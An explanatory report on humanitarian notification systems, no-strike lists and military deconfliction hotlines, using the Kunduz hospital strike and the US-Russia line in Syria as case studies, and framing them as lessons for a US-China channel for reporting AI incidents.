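# Conflict deconfliction systems and their lessons for military AI incident channels

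## What notification systems, deconfliction lines and hotlines do

Conflict deconfliction is the exchange of information in or near a war to prevent mistaken attacks on people, places or forces. Armies, governments, the United Nations and aid organisations all run channels for it, ranging from online platforms with duty officers to a phone number that someone has agreed to answer. The term was originally military. *Reviewing Guidance and Perspectives on Humanitarian Notification Systems for Deconfliction* (Bebbington, Fang-Horvath et al., 2022) traces the idea to efforts in the 1970s to stop allies in the same area from shooting at one another. By the early 2000s, aid workers were making similar arrangements case by case with individual liaison officers. Formal systems followed the NATO-led intervention in Libya in 2011, most of them under the UN Office for the Coordination of Humanitarian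 Affairs (OCHA).

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for telling each other about serious AI incidents. The channel will face the old problem of getting a rival to believe a message. Armies are also putting AI into the software that proposes targets. Whether that software avoids proposing a hospital as a target depends in part on whether its data include the hospital's location.

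### Three kinds of channel

In a humanitarian notification, an aid group tells an armed party where it is. Chatham House, the London research institute, describes notification as a voluntary and structured way for aid organisations to share the location of their offices and warehouses and the movements of their convoys. Such systems mostly appear where the armed party sees little of what is on the ground, usually because it is fighting from the air. Until recently only states flew large numbers of air strikes, so OCHA has mainly dealt with states, even in wars where one side is an armed group.

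A deconfliction line lets armies operating in the same area, often without being allies, tell each other their flight paths, positions and times. American and Russian forces ran such a line over Syria. Both sides are armed, so an officer who ignores a call today may badly need the other side to answer tomorrow. An aid group that shares its coordinates with an army has no such leverage. Its only real sanction is to stop sending them, which would put its own staff at risk.

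A government uses an incident line to tell a rival that what it is seeing is an accident. The line is usually a hotline, a standing link between governments or defence ministries for use in a crisis. The message arrives after something has gone wrong, and the recipient can do little to check it. A drone can photograph the roof of a clinic, but no sensor shows whether somebody meant to launch a missile, so the message is about as credible as the caller.

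In practice people blur these categories, even in the names they give the systems. Bebbington and colleagues counted 13 humanitarian systems in 11 countries and territories since 2011, ten set up by OCHA and three by USAID, the American government's aid agency. The names varied from place to place, and one system was called "emergency coordination". The study splits each system into two jobs: aid groups notify, and armies deconflict, which means planning their operations around the information they receive. In its 2018 field handbook, OCHA made the same distinction and asked aid workers not to use the term "deconfliction mechanism" on its own. *Humanitarian Notification Systems (HNS)*, an explainer by the Norwegian Refugee Council for its own staff, adds that aid groups now avoid the older term "deconfliction" because it sounds military.

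The International Committee of the Red Cross and the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) stay outside the shared systems and deal with the warring parties directly, because neither wants an intermediary when negotiating for its own safety. According to Chatham House, MSF gives the location of its facilities to every party present, including armed groups. It also marks the buildings with an emblem or its logo, because coordinates are of little use to fighters without aircraft.

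### One notification, step by step

Yemen has the best-documented system. A Saudi-led coalition entered the war there in March 2015, and a month later OCHA set up a channel to the coalition at the request of the aid agencies' joint leadership in the country. OCHA's training slides, *Humanitarian Notification System* (2023), describe the whole notification process, using a trip from Sanaa to Ibb as one example.

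The aid group first fills in an online form with its route by governorate and district, a table of stops with coordinates and times, the type and weight of the cargo, and the names of everyone travelling, including drivers. It also uploads photographs of each vehicle's number plates and roof logo. OCHA must receive all this at least 50 hours before departure, or 26 in an emergency. The coalition itself required 48 hours' notice, or 24 in an emergency, and OCHA needed an hour or two to do its part.

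OCHA's liaison team in Riyadh then reviews the form, writes a cover letter and emails the package to the coalition's Evacuation and Humanitarian Operations Committee. One duty officer at a time handles all communication with the committee, so that the committee never gets conflicting accounts, and numbers the notifications by hand. OCHA's *Humanitarian Notification System (HNS)* (2021), the operating procedure for Yemen, makes the sender responsible for the accuracy of the data. OCHA reviews only the paperwork and does not check whether a building is at the location given on the form or what happens inside it.

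A foreign ministry representative is the first person on the coalition's side to deal with queries, so information meant for the people who plan air strikes goes through a diplomat first. Chatham House would prefer notifications to go straight to the military hierarchy, but notes that some states have not allowed this.

The committee answers in writing, usually within 24 hours. The desired answer is "Acknowledged." "Returned" means that the committee could not process the notification, for instance because it came late or had wrong coordinates. OCHA's slides also list cases in which the committee's system was down, the committee did not respond, or it said it had never received the email.

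Fixed sites such as offices, warehouses and guest houses go through a slower process. Aid groups fill in a spreadsheet, and every second week OCHA merges the new entries, converts them to a map file and sends out the update on a Thursday. The update usually takes effect about 48 hours later. A warehouse that opened just after one update could be left out until the next, two weeks later, though its owner could submit a temporary notification in the meantime.

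The American-led coalition fighting in Iraq and Syria received simpler notifications. OCHA's *Guidance for Submitting Humanitarian Location Information in Syria and Iraq* (2015) allowed groups to give notice by email, in any format, 72 hours ahead. A sample notice from an invented charity describes three white vehicles leaving Tartus at 8 a.m., passing a petrol station at Baniyas and a castle at Masyaf, and reaching Salhab at 11 a.m., with coordinates for each point. The coalition confirmed receipt and supplied an emergency contact. If the convoy ran more than two hours off schedule or strayed more than 1.5 kilometres from its route, the group had to tell OCHA as soon as possible so that OCHA could tell the coalition.

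Those tolerances suggest that convoys are harder to deconflict than fixed sites. A clinic's coordinates stay accurate for years, but a convoy's go out of date within minutes. A notification about a convoy helps only if news of a delay, such as a flat tyre, passes through the same chain of people as quickly as the original form did.

### From the notification to the no-strike list

OCHA's procedure ends with the acknowledgement. The aid group hopes the receiving military will then add the location to its no-strike list, a database of places it must not attack. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an instruction the Pentagon has since replaced, describes how this worked in US forces.

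The process began with a nomination, and the instruction gave outsiders a key role in supplying the location and function of civilian sites. An analyst at the regional command had to check each nomination. The intelligence office responsible for that type of site then approved the entry and its category code in a central database. The regional commander, or someone with delegated authority, approved the list. Subordinate commanders had to pass it down to every level, where officers could lay it over their strike-planning maps. Staff had to check short-notice targets against the list before anyone engaged them. If a nominated site appeared to be in danger, the command could add it before checking it.

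The coordinates pass through many steps and can stall at any of them. Units without access to the database got the list by email, web posting or message traffic. The Joint Chiefs warned that delays in distributing changes raised the risk of unintended damage.

So a notification is separate from a no-strike list. An aid group writes a notification about its own people and premises, while the army compiles the no-strike list, most of it without help. American staff began by searching their database for protected types of site. The most sensitive category included hospitals, schools, places of worship, embassies, refugee camps, dams and the property of international and non-governmental organisations. A second category covered housing, markets, public utilities and food stores. A hospital should therefore have been on the list even if nobody had notified the army about it, while a notified office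 could be missing if its details were held up before reaching the list.

A site can also be put on the list for political reasons, even if the law does not require its protection. The Joint Chiefs allowed sites to be added to protect relations with coalition partners and local populations. NATO's practice has a political element too. According to a German reservation printed at the front of *AJP-3.9* (2016), NATO's targeting doctrine, the list consists of whatever the North Atlantic Council, the alliance's governing body of member states, has designated as protected.

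The two also differ in how a site is removed. American commanders who judged that a school had become an arms store could give it a second, military category code in the database, and had to take it off the no-strike list before approving a strike. An aid group has a harder choice when an armed group seizes its warehouse. Leaving the warehouse on the notified list may make the aid group look as though it is shielding a military target, but removing that one entry in effect gives intelligence to the armed group's opponent and ends the aid group's neutrality. Chatham House recommends updating the whole list at regular intervals and never giving reasons, as some systems already do, so that no single removal stands out.

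OCHA itself has blurred the distinction by using "No Strike List" for its own index of notified sites in its *No Strike List Guidelines* for Yemen. Its training slides still included the phrase in brackets years later. NRC recommends "permanently notified sites" instead, arguing that the older name encourages people to treat anything not on the list as a fair target.

### What a notification changes in law

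International humanitarian law, also known as the law of armed conflict, forbids attacks on civilians, hospitals and aid workers. Attackers must do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and must presume that a normally civilian building is civilian if there is doubt. The law does not mention notification systems, so a clinic that never sent its coordinates has the same legal protection as one that did. OCHA's procedure for Yemen states that removing a site from the notified list does not change its legal status. Participation is voluntary in both Yemen and Syria, and OCHA's *Syrian Arab Republic* (2024) states that notification does not alter the obligations of those who receive it.

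A notification is also not a request for permission. According to Chatham House, a state must first accept a relief operation on its territory, and warring parties may impose controls such as fixed routes and hours. After that, an aid group does not need authorisation for each trip.

Notification is legally voluntary, but practice has drifted far from that. The Saudi-led coalition would not acknowledge any movement in Yemen between six in the evening and six in the morning. In some countries, the UN's own security rules required an acknowledgement before staff could travel, so a slow reply had the same effect as a refusal. In Yemen, aid groups used the same platform to give notice of convoys and to apply for clearance for ships, and a ship bound for Hudaydah needed permission from a coalition warship to enter. NRC cites a 2022 evaluation of the aid effort in Yemen, which found that a lack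 of proof of notification had often held up movements that did not legally require it.

A notification is also not a guarantee from either side. The army does not promise to hold its fire, and the aid group does not promise that the site will stay free of fighters. Nor does the aid group have a duty to report military activity nearby. If fighters move in, the site can become a lawful target, though a hospital keeps its special protection until the attacker has given a warning. A strike on a notified site is therefore not automatically unlawful, and each case needs its own inquiry.

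An attack in Ukraine shows that giving notice of an aid mission does not guarantee its safety. On 14 May 2026, two drones hit a clearly marked UN vehicle that was bringing food and solar lamps to a district of Kherson. Both Russian and Ukrainian authorities had known of the mission in advance, according to United Nations in Ukraine's *Humanitarians Must Be Protected While Safely Delivering Aid to Those in Need* (2026). The team got out safely. The UN did not name an attacker, and it is unclear whether the drones' operators were unaware of the mission or knew about it and attacked anyway. These two failures look the same from the outside, but the remedy for the first is better communications and the remedy for the second is punishment.

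A notification changes the evidence available after a strike, when much depends on what the attacker knew or could have found out. An army that has acknowledged a set of coordinates will struggle to claim it didn't know what was there. Chatham House counts notification as one factor among many that an investigation would weigh. Stanford Law School's *Humanitarian Notification Systems* describes a prototype that was meant to keep a permanent record of every notification in case of a dispute. The team that developed it included MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and finished its work in January 2023.

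Verification means establishing what was hit, by whom and why, in a way that the other side or an outsider can accept. A record of what the army received is not enough for that, and the notification systems have no process for establishing the rest. OCHA passes the message on but does not investigate violations. Unless an independent body steps in, the duty to investigate falls on the warring parties, including the one that fired the weapon.

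## The US strike on the Kunduz hospital in 2015

One of the best-documented strikes on a notified site took place in Kunduz, a city in northern Afghanistan, on 3 October 2015. Shortly after 2 a.m., an American AC-130 gunship, a transport plane fitted with heavy guns, opened fire on a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF). The attack killed 42 people, including 14 MSF staff. The American military had the hospital's correct coordinates on its no-strike list, but the crew did not have the list available.

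Most of what the public knows comes from two accounts. MSF (2015) published an internal review a month after the attack, drawing on staff interviews, phone records and satellite images. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which then oversaw American forces in the Middle East and Afghanistan, released the military's investigation in April 2016. The accounts agree on the coordinates and on when MSF first called for help, but differ on how long the firing lasted.

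### How the coordinates reached the list

MSF had run the hospital, a 92-bed trauma centre, since August 2011. It was the only one of its kind in north-eastern Afghanistan. MSF negotiates its own safety with each warring party, so it had agreements with the health authorities of both the government and the armed opposition. Military commanders on all sides, including American special forces, endorsed the terms, which included a ban on weapons inside the compound.

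On 28 September 2015 heavy fighting broke out in the city, and that evening two Taliban fighters came to the hospital gate to say that they now controlled the area. The next day MSF emailed the hospital's coordinates again to the US Department of Defense, the US army in Kabul and the Afghan interior and defence ministries. It sent one point for the main hospital building and one for the administrative office, roughly 40 metres apart. The Department of Defense and the US army confirmed receipt and assured MSF that they had passed the coordinates to the right people. A UN intermediary also confirmed sending them to Resolute Support, the NATO-led mission in Afghanistan.

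Every step that an aid group can see or influence had worked before the attack. MSF had written confirmation from two American recipients four days earlier. According to CENTCOM's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan*, MSF gave the correct grid coordinates to several US officials, and the location was entered properly in the no-strike database.

On 1 October, a US government official in Washington asked MSF whether a large number of Taliban were "holed up" in the hospital or at any other MSF site. MSF answered that the hospital was full of patients, including wounded Taliban. It estimated that about 65 of its 130 patients on 30 September were Taliban fighters. Their presence did not change the hospital's protection, since wounded fighters in a hospital are no longer combatants. Also on 1 October, a UN liaison officer advised MSF staff to stay within the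 coordinates MSF had sent, because bombing was under way in the city.

### Why the crew fired on the wrong building

The gunship was supporting American special forces, who were supporting an Afghan unit on the ground. Its intended target was a Taliban-controlled compound about 400 metres from the hospital. The crew was looking for a building that matched a description, and the hospital broadly matched it. The crew had viewed the hospital earlier and turned the aircraft's weapons systems back to it before firing. Both the crew and the ground force commander believed that the aircraft was firing on the compound.

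The military already held data that was much better for locating a building than a description. MSF's two points were precise enough to tell one part of the compound from another, and the targeting error was ten times the distance between them. But the crew did not have ready access to the no-strike database during the strike. American commanders later had the list loaded onto aircraft before take-off so that crews would depend less on communications after launch, which suggests that this crew would have needed to receive it in flight. *Centcom Commander* (Garamone, 2016) reported that General Joseph Votel, the head of CENTCOM, blamed communications and equipment failures as well as human error.

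The intended target was a different building, so checking its location against the no-strike list would presumably have turned up nothing. The hospital would have appeared only if someone had compared the list with the location where the guns were aimed. The aircrew was best placed to make that comparison but did not have the list.

The crew had some visual clues to what the building was. On 2 October, when the fighting nearby eased, MSF staff put two flags on the roof in addition to the one at the entrance. The hospital also had a generator, which made it one of the few buildings in the city with full electricity that night. CENTCOM's investigators replied, in effect, that the hospital had no internationally recognised symbol, such as a red cross or red crescent, that a crew could readily see at night. Both accounts can be true, since a cloth flag with a charity's logo may identify a hospital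 to a fighter at the gate but be of little help to an aircrew in the dark.

*Improving Protection of Humanitarian Organizations in Armed Conflict* (Lewis, 2022) treats markings as a backup for when data exchange fails. Lewis, a civilian-harm specialist at the American defence research organisation CNA, proposes markings that several kinds of sensor can detect, and wants operators' own displays to show information about aid sites. A better marking might have saved the Kunduz hospital. However, the military already knew where the hospital was, so the missing red cross on its roof explains only why the last safeguard failed.

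CENTCOM's investigators also listed fatigue, a high pace of operations, and poor communication and coordination between the crew and the people on the ground. They concluded that nobody in the aircraft or the ground force knew during the firing that the building was a hospital.

### The calls to stop the firing

The first shots were fired at about 2.08 a.m. according to CENTCOM, and between 2.00 and 2.08 according to MSF's staff. The hospital held 105 patients, 149 MSF staff and a delegate of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). Surgeons were using two of the three operating theatres to catch up on delayed operations during a quiet night.

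MSF's first call went out at 2.19. Its phone log, in local time, gives the main contacts over the next hour.

| Time | MSF's message | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 2.19 | Kabul office calls Resolute Support: the hospital has come under air attack | None in the log at this point |
| 2.20 | Kabul office calls the ICRC | None in the log |
| 2.32 | Kabul office calls OCHA's civil-military liaison | 2.45: liaison texts that the news has gone through "several channels" |
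| 2.32 | New York office calls a Department of Defense contact in Washington | None in the log; New York calls again at 3.10 and 3.14 |
| 2.47 | Kabul office texts Resolute Support: one colleague dead, many missing | 2.52: contact is sorry and still does not know what happened |
| 2.50 | Kabul office tells the Afghan interior ministry | Official promises to contact ground forces |
| 2.56 | Kabul office texts Resolute Support, insisting that the strikes stop | 2.59: "I'll do my best, praying for you all" |
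| 3.07 | Kabul office texts OCHA's liaison: the hospital is on fire | 3.09: liaison asks whether the firing has stopped |
| 3.13 | Kabul office texts OCHA's liaison: the firing has stopped | 3.15: liaison lists the American, NATO and Afghan commands it has told |

MSF had contacts in many places who could receive coordinates or pass on a message, but nothing in the log suggests that any of them could speak to the aircraft. News of the strike had to pass through several levels of command to reach the American special forces commander on the ground, who eventually realised what the gunship was shooting at and stopped it.

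The message was also hard to interpret. MSF could report that its hospital was under attack, but there was fighting all around Kunduz and it was not clear at first who was responsible. On the American side, everyone directly involved believed that the gunship was firing on a Taliban compound 400 metres away. An officer who heard "the hospital is under attack" and knew about the gunship's mission had two reports that did not obviously describe the same event. To connect them, someone had to suspect that the crew was wrong about its own target. CENTCOM's investigators found that several American personnel took inadequate steps during these minutes.

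CENTCOM says that the firing lasted half an hour and stopped at about 2.38. On that timeline, it continued for 19 minutes after MSF's first call, and 14 minutes after the firing stopped, Resolute Support's contact still did not know what had happened. MSF's staff estimated that the strikes lasted about an hour, or an hour and a quarter according to some, and ended between 3.00 and 3.15. If so, the firing continued for at least 40 minutes after the first call.

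The phone log fits MSF's longer estimate, since the Kabul office was still demanding an end to the strikes at 2.56. But the staff sending those messages were in Kabul and New York and relied on reports from Kunduz, where the main building was burning. The log is therefore good evidence of whom MSF called and when, but weaker evidence of when the last round landed. CENTCOM presumably had better records of the aircraft's fire, but much of its evidence is classified, so outsiders can't compare those records with the log.

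### What the military changed

General John Campbell, who commanded American forces in Afghanistan, ordered most of the reforms that CENTCOM (2016) announced with the investigation's findings. Aircraft would now carry the no-strike database and other key information from the start of a flight. Staff checked the coordinates of MSF's sites and similar facilities in Afghanistan. Campbell also ordered a review of the whole targeting process and gave MSF's leadership direct contact details for the American command centre in the country.

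These changes match the failures fairly closely. With the list loaded in advance, a crew still has it if the communications system fails. A direct contact removes several of the relays that slowed MSF's messages, although the officer who answers still has to work out which aircraft is firing and persuade its crew that they are attacking the wrong building.

Campbell's order on using the no-strike list was less new. CENTCOM described it as "reinforcing" the list's application, and the Joint Chiefs' instruction already required staff to consult it. The reminder could be useful in a force that had just hit a listed hospital, but it would not help a crew that did not have the list. In November 2015 the command also gave more than 9,000 personnel extra training on the rules of engagement. Its revised tactical directive and targeting procedures are classified.

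American commanders made condolence payments to more than 170 people and families. The Department of Defense also approved $5.7 million to rebuild the hospital. Just Security's *Humanitarian Notification in Gaza is Broken* (2024) describes this money as a payment to MSF, but according to CENTCOM it was for the building, which belonged to the Afghan government.

### Who should investigate

Campbell also ordered the investigation, so the commander of the force that had fired decided whether to accept the findings. To make it more independent, the military brought in three generals from outside Afghanistan to run it. Their team visited the hospital, interviewed more than 65 witnesses, including hospital staff, and collected over 3,000 pages of evidence. The team had full access to classified material, which an outside body might well not have had.

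Campbell concluded that some personnel had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. The investigators identified 16 people, including a general, for possible discipline. Senior commanders then removed one officer from command and reprimanded, counselled or retrained others. Boards reviewed the flight certification of three aircrew members. All these measures were administrative, and the commanders justified them by saying that the errors were unintentional and that faulty equipment had contributed.

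The same reasoning kept the military from calling the attack a war crime, a term it said is "typically reserved for intentional acts". MSF had argued the opposite (Texas Public Radio, 2016). The dispute is partly about law. Lewis writes that a reckless attack on an aid organisation can also amount to a war crime. Under that standard, showing that nobody knew the building was a hospital would not settle the question. An investigator would also have to ask how great a risk the crew and its commanders knowingly took when they fired on a building they had identified by description.

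The other part is the factual question of whether US forces knew they were attacking a hospital. MSF's general director, Christopher Stokes, said that from inside the hospital the attack appeared to have been "conducted with a purpose to kill and destroy". MSF said the strikes hit the main building repeatedly and precisely and left the rest of the compound comparatively untouched. That precision does not establish that the crew knew the building was a hospital, because a crew convinced it was looking at a Taliban compound would have aimed just as carefully. An investigator would need evidence of what people in the aircraft and the chain of command believed, and the Americans held that evidence. Stokes acknowledged that MSF did not have the view from the cockpit.

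On 7 October 2015, four days after the attack, MSF (2015) therefore called for an outside inquiry by the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, a standing body that can examine alleged violations of the law of armed conflict if the warring parties consent. The commission said it was available, but neither the American nor the Afghan government had agreed by 5 November, when MSF published its review.

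The US government publicly maintained that its own investigation was sufficient. Carter (2016), in *Statement by Secretary of Defense Ash Carter on the Kunduz Investigation Report*, called it "thorough and transparent" and supported the generals' disciplinary decisions. Eight years later, Just Security's article also presents the American response as an example of how a military should learn from a strike on an aid group that had notified it. It would reserve outside investigations for forces that fail to correct themselves.

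That is a reasonable way to improve targeting, and the reforms at Kunduz were specific and quick, but it does less to help an aid group decide whether to believe the findings. Each side depended on the other's word. The investigators first reported at least 30 deaths, MSF later raised the number to 42, and the US government relied mainly on MSF's figures without verifying them independently. MSF had to rely on the US military for the cause of the attack. It received a two-hour oral briefing from Votel's team on 28 April 2016, nearly seven months after the attack, and could read the report only when the military published it online the next day (MSF 2016).

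## The line between US and Russian forces in Syria

MSF had nobody to call in Kunduz who could speak to the gunship. That same autumn, the American military set up a line to Russian forces in Syria that led directly to the officers running the air war. Russia began bombing there in late September 2015 to keep President Bashar al-Assad in power. It gave almost no notice to the American-led coalition already flying over the country to fight the Islamic State (IS). *Collision Avoidance* (Weiss and Ng, 2019), a Carnegie Endowment study, describes how a three-star Russian general walked into the American defence attaché's office in Baghdad and demanded that the United States stop its flights over Syria.

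The flights continued, and in October the two governments signed a memorandum of understanding on air safety.

### What the two sides shared and withheld

The memorandum required aircrews to fly professionally, keep a safe distance and use agreed radio frequencies. The two militaries also set up a telephone line on the ground and a working group to deal with problems, as Ferdinando reported in *U.S., Russia Sign Memorandum on Air Safety in Syria* for the Pentagon's news service. According to Inside Defense's *US, Russia sign Syrian airspace agreement*, the rules covered drones as well as piloted aircraft, and the Pentagon kept the exact terms secret at Russia's request. When reporters asked how far a safe distance was, Pentagon spokesman Peter Cook replied that anything that seemed threatening or hostile could be a violation.

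The telephone line ran between the coalition's air operations centre in Qatar and Russia's Khmeimim air base in Syria, and both sides staffed it around the clock. Colonels normally made the calls. By May 2017 generals occasionally did too, according to Military Times' *US increases use of deconfliction hotline with Russia amid pending operation* (2017). Lieutenant General Jeffrey Harrigian, who commanded American air forces in the region, later described daily conversations.

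More senior channels developed alongside the line. When Turkey shot down a Russian jet in November 2015, General Joseph Dunford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, contacted his Russian counterpart, Valery Gerasimov, to prevent retaliation against coalition aircraft. The two men continued to handle disputes that officers in the region could not settle. In summer 2017, as ground forces backed by each side converged on the same valley, the two militaries added a channel for ground operations.

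The memorandum excluded sharing intelligence and target information. Congress's defence budget law for 2015 had banned military cooperation with Russia, so American officers insisted that they "deconflicted" with the Russians and never coordinated with them. In practice they told the Russians just enough to keep Russian personnel out of the way.

In October 2015, Vladimir Putin complained that the Americans had refused to give Russia targets that were certain to be terrorists. He said Russia had then asked, "Then tell us, where shouldn't we be bombing?" and got no answer to that either. Most early Russian strikes hit groups other than IS, including rebels whom Washington supported, and a list of places to avoid would have shown Russian planners where those rebels were.

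### Twenty-seven minutes near Deir ez-Zor

On 17 September 2016, American, British, Danish and Australian air forces bombed a camp near Deir ez-Zor, in eastern Syria, because they believed it belonged to IS. The men there were almost certainly Syrian government troops.

The mistake began with one vehicle, which analysts labelled as IS early on after watching it from the air for hours, according to Brigadier General Richard Coe, who led the American inquiry. When the people at the camp treated its occupants as friends, the analysts concluded that the whole camp was IS. Air Force Times' *Investigation* (2016) reports that one analyst saw a tank on the video feed and typed into a chat room that this "can't possibly be ISIL", another name for IS. The warning never reached the people making the decision. The tank did not trouble others in the operations centre because they had recently seen IS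 seize a Syrian army tank in the same area. Oakford (2016), writing for the monitoring group Airwars, adds that someone reported a possible flag shortly before the strike, but the staff were too busy to respond.

The coalition had one more chance to catch the error when its operations centre called the Russians to tell them about the strike in advance, which it had not done for any strike since the line opened. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Mistaken Targeting, Communication Delays Caused Strike on Syrian Forces*, the coalition was trying to clear the airspace for a large group of aircraft in an area where it had not operated before. But the American on the phone gave the wrong location, so the Russians thought the bombs would fall several kilometres from the real target and raised no objection.

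The Pentagon initially cited Russia's silence in its own defence. Its spokesman, Cook, said that it had told Moscow about its plans and that "no concerns were voiced" (Janjevic, 2016, *Moscow slams US for bombing Syrian army*). Two months later, Coe's team concluded that Russia may have raised no concerns because the US had given it the wrong location.

The bombing started at 1.55 p.m. When the Russians realised that it was hitting Syrian troops, they called the operations centre and asked for their usual contact, who was on the other side of the base. A colonel answered, but they declined to give him the message. By Oakford's account they hung up, called again and then waited on hold while staff fetched the officer they knew. The warning took 27 minutes to get through. In that time the coalition carried out 15 of its 37 strikes, and it stopped as soon as the message arrived.

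The Russians were already on the phone to the building that controlled the aircraft, but they were held up because they preferred to speak to a particular officer they had come to rely on. Nobody seems to have agreed what a caller should do in an emergency if that officer was away from his desk.

The inquiry recommended that the two sides pass urgent safety information to whoever answers the call. Pellerin's *U.S. Air Forces Central Command Completes Dayr Az Zawr Investigation* reports that the Americans had already changed how they used the line by the time Coe presented his findings.

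The public learned of the 27-minute delay only from those findings. On the day of the strike, CENTCOM (2016) announced that the coalition had halted the attack "immediately" when Russian officials informed it of the problem. This was true once the message arrived, but the announcement did not mention the delay before that. In a summary quoted by Ynetnews, the investigators called the delay "unfortunate" and said the outcome would have been worse if the Russians had not called.

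Both statements are fair. Without the line, the coalition might have dropped everything it had planned to. We don't know how many people the delay killed, partly because the total death toll is disputed. Coe's team could not visit the site and confirmed 15 deaths from video, though he thought the real number was much higher. Russia put the toll at 62, and the Syrian Observatory for Human Rights, a monitoring group, put it at more than 80.

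### Why Moscow doubted that it was an accident

The American strike on Russia's ally came five days into a ceasefire that the United States and Russia had negotiated. If the truce held for seven days, the two militaries were due to begin sharing target data and coordinating air strikes. The White House and the State Department supported this plan, but the Pentagon and the CIA opposed it.

Vitaly Churkin, Russia's ambassador to the UN, said the timing and other circumstances suggested a possible "provocation", according to TASS's *US violates ceasefire by delivering airstrike at Syrian troops*. He also said Washington had promised Damascus in 2014 not to attack Syrian government forces. The Russian Foreign Ministry described the pilots' actions as somewhere between criminal negligence and direct connivance with IS.

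Putin gave two more reasons in an interview a month later, which TASS reported in *US undermines Syria ceasefire agreements*. An American defence official had said that the strike took days to prepare, and Putin asked how anyone could make a mistake after that. He also pointed out that IS had attacked the same position straight after the bombing, and sarcastically suggested that this was perhaps a coincidence too.

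Air planners normally choose between deliberate targeting, in which they spend days or weeks validating a target, and dynamic targeting, in which they move fast and must question their assumptions as they go. The inquiry found that planners at Deir ez-Zor mixed the two. They had watched the camp long enough to feel sure of what it was, but they neither put it through the checks of deliberate targeting nor challenged their conclusions in real time. Further surveillance seemed to confirm the original label. CENTCOM's *U.S Air Forces Central Command completes Dayr Az Zawr investigation* (2016) lists "confirmation bias" and "improper labeling" among the causes.

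The IS attack proves little, because fighters who had been contesting that ground would naturally attack a position someone else had just bombed, whether or not they knew why it had been bombed.

The calls on the line also suggest that the strike was an accident. A planner who wanted to destroy a Syrian unit would hardly have phoned Syria's main ally beforehand, or called off the aircraft when that ally complained. But the Americans had given the wrong location, which kept Russia from preventing the strike. A suspicious Russian officer could see that error as deliberate deception, so it also made the American explanation harder to believe.

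Coe's inquiry could not do much to change Russian minds. His team interviewed more than 70 people and studied over 250 pages of testimony, but the military published only a heavily redacted summary. Harrigian, whose command ran the operations centre, had ordered the inquiry, and Coe had held authority to approve strikes in the same campaign the year before. He found that everyone had acted in good faith, and nobody faced discipline. These facts don't make the findings wrong, and an accident remains by far the most likely explanation. But Russia had to take the American military's word, as MSF had after Kunduz, and a government trying to explain an AI malfunction to a rival would be in much the same position as the US was.

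John Kerry, the US secretary of state, called the attack "a terrible accident" at the United Nations, and Washington sent Damascus its regrets through Moscow. On 19 September the Syrian army, which had already broken the ceasefire, declared it over. The line had ended the bombing within about half an hour of the first call, but the two governments argued about what the bombing meant in front of the press, not over the line.

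### The battle near Khasham

By 2017 the main danger had moved to the ground. The Syrian Democratic Forces (SDF), a US-backed Kurdish and Arab force, and the Russian-backed Syrian army were both advancing into the Euphrates valley as IS collapsed. American and Russian officers agreed on a boundary that broadly followed the river, with the SDF to the east and government forces to the west. Brett McGurk, the American envoy to the coalition, later summed up the American warning to the Russians: "If you cross that river, we'll kill you."

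In November 2017 the two sides agreed to notify each other before any crossing. They also let government forces keep a small area on the eastern bank. According to Robert Hamilton, the first head of the American ground deconfliction cell, the attackers set out from this area three months later.

Their target was a gas plant near the village of Khasham, where about 30 American special forces soldiers were working with the SDF. The coalition watched troops and equipment gather for a week. In CENTCOM's *Department Of Defense Press Briefing by Lieutenant General Harrigian* (2018), Harrigian said his staff used the line that week to remind the Russians who was at the plant. The Russians replied that they did not control the fighters. American surveillance had picked up Russian speech on the fighters' radios, according to a New York Times reconstruction carried in SBS's *How a four-hour battle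 between Russian mercenaries and US commandos unfolded*.

At about 10.30 p.m. on 7 February 2018, a force of around 500 opened fire on the outpost with tanks, artillery and mortars. For the first 15 minutes, American officers called their Russian counterparts and urged them to stop the attack. When that failed, the Americans fired warning shots and then attacked with drones, jets, bombers, gunships and helicopters for about three hours. James Mattis, the defence secretary, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the Russian high command in Syria had "assured us it was not their people", and that he then ordered the force's destruction.

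American officials believed most of the attackers worked for Wagner, a Russian mercenary company. No Americans were hurt, and Pentagon documents put the number of dead at 200 to 300. According to RFE/RL's *Moscow* (2018), Russia's Foreign Ministry said five Russians, none of them soldiers, might have died, and dismissed the higher figures as "disinformation".

The Russian officers on the line may have been lying, or they may not have known what Wagner was doing. Russia's Defence Ministry told TASS that a Syrian militia unit had failed to inform the local Russian command about its operation. Weiss and Ng cite reports of intercepted messages in which Wagner's backer, Yevgeny Prigozhin, told officials in Moscow and Damascus that a Russian minister had approved the attack. They also cite Russian press accounts of a feud between Prigozhin and the Defence Ministry, which might have made officers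 willing to disown his men. Weiss and Ng conclude that the public evidence is not enough to determine whether the officers lied or didn't know.

The calls could not have worked, because the Russian officers either had no authority to order Wagner to stop or were covering for it and did not want to.

The line still helped that night, because the coalition learned over it, before opening fire, that Russia would not claim the force as its own. The coalition could therefore bomb hundreds of men without openly attacking the Russian military, and the denial made it awkward for Russia to retaliate on their behalf. This may well have kept the battle from spreading, but it left the attackers without protection from either army. Harrigian would not say whether the Russians had objected to the strikes, only that the conversations were "professional" before, during and after the battle.

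Weiss and Ng's history describes at least six occasions, including Khasham, when one side used the line to try to stop an ongoing attack.

| Date | Attack | Call | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2016 | Russian jets bomb a coalition garrison at al-Tanf, near the Jordanian border | Americans ask the Russians to call it off | Russian jets strike again 90 minutes later |
| September 2016 | Coalition jets bomb Syrian troops near Deir ez-Zor | Russians object; message takes 27 minutes | Coalition stops at once |
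| May 2017 | Syrian column enters the agreed security zone around al-Tanf | Americans ask the Russians for help | Column ignores warnings; coalition bombs it |
| June 2017 | Pro-government forces attack an SDF-held town near Tabqa | Coalition asks the Russians to calm things down | Attack continues; American jet shoots down a Syrian bomber |
| September 2017 | Russian jets bomb a position holding SDF fighters and coalition advisers | Americans try to stop the strike | Strike continues |
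| February 2018 | Mercenaries and pro-government forces attack the outpost near Khasham | Americans call for 15 minutes | Attack continues; American aircraft destroy the force |

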